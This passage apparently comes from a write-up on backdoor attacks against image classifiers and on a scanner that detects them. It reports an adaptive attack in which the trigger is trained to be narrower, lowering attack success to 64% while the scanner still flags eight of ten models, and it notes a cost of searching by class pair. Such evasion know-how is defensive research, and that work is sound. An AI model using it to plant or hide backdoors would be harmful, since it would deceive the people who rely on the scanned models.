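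The paper reports a related test in which the attacker trained the model to ignore slightly altered copies of the trigger by adding training images with these copies and correct labels. Attack success fell to an average of 64%, and the scanner still detected eight of the ten models. The extra images limited which patterns would activate the backdoor, but the attacker still intended the exact trigger to work on any image.

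Searching by pair would require clean images of each possible source class. The defender would then lose one of the scanner's main conveniences, that it needs none of the customer's own data.
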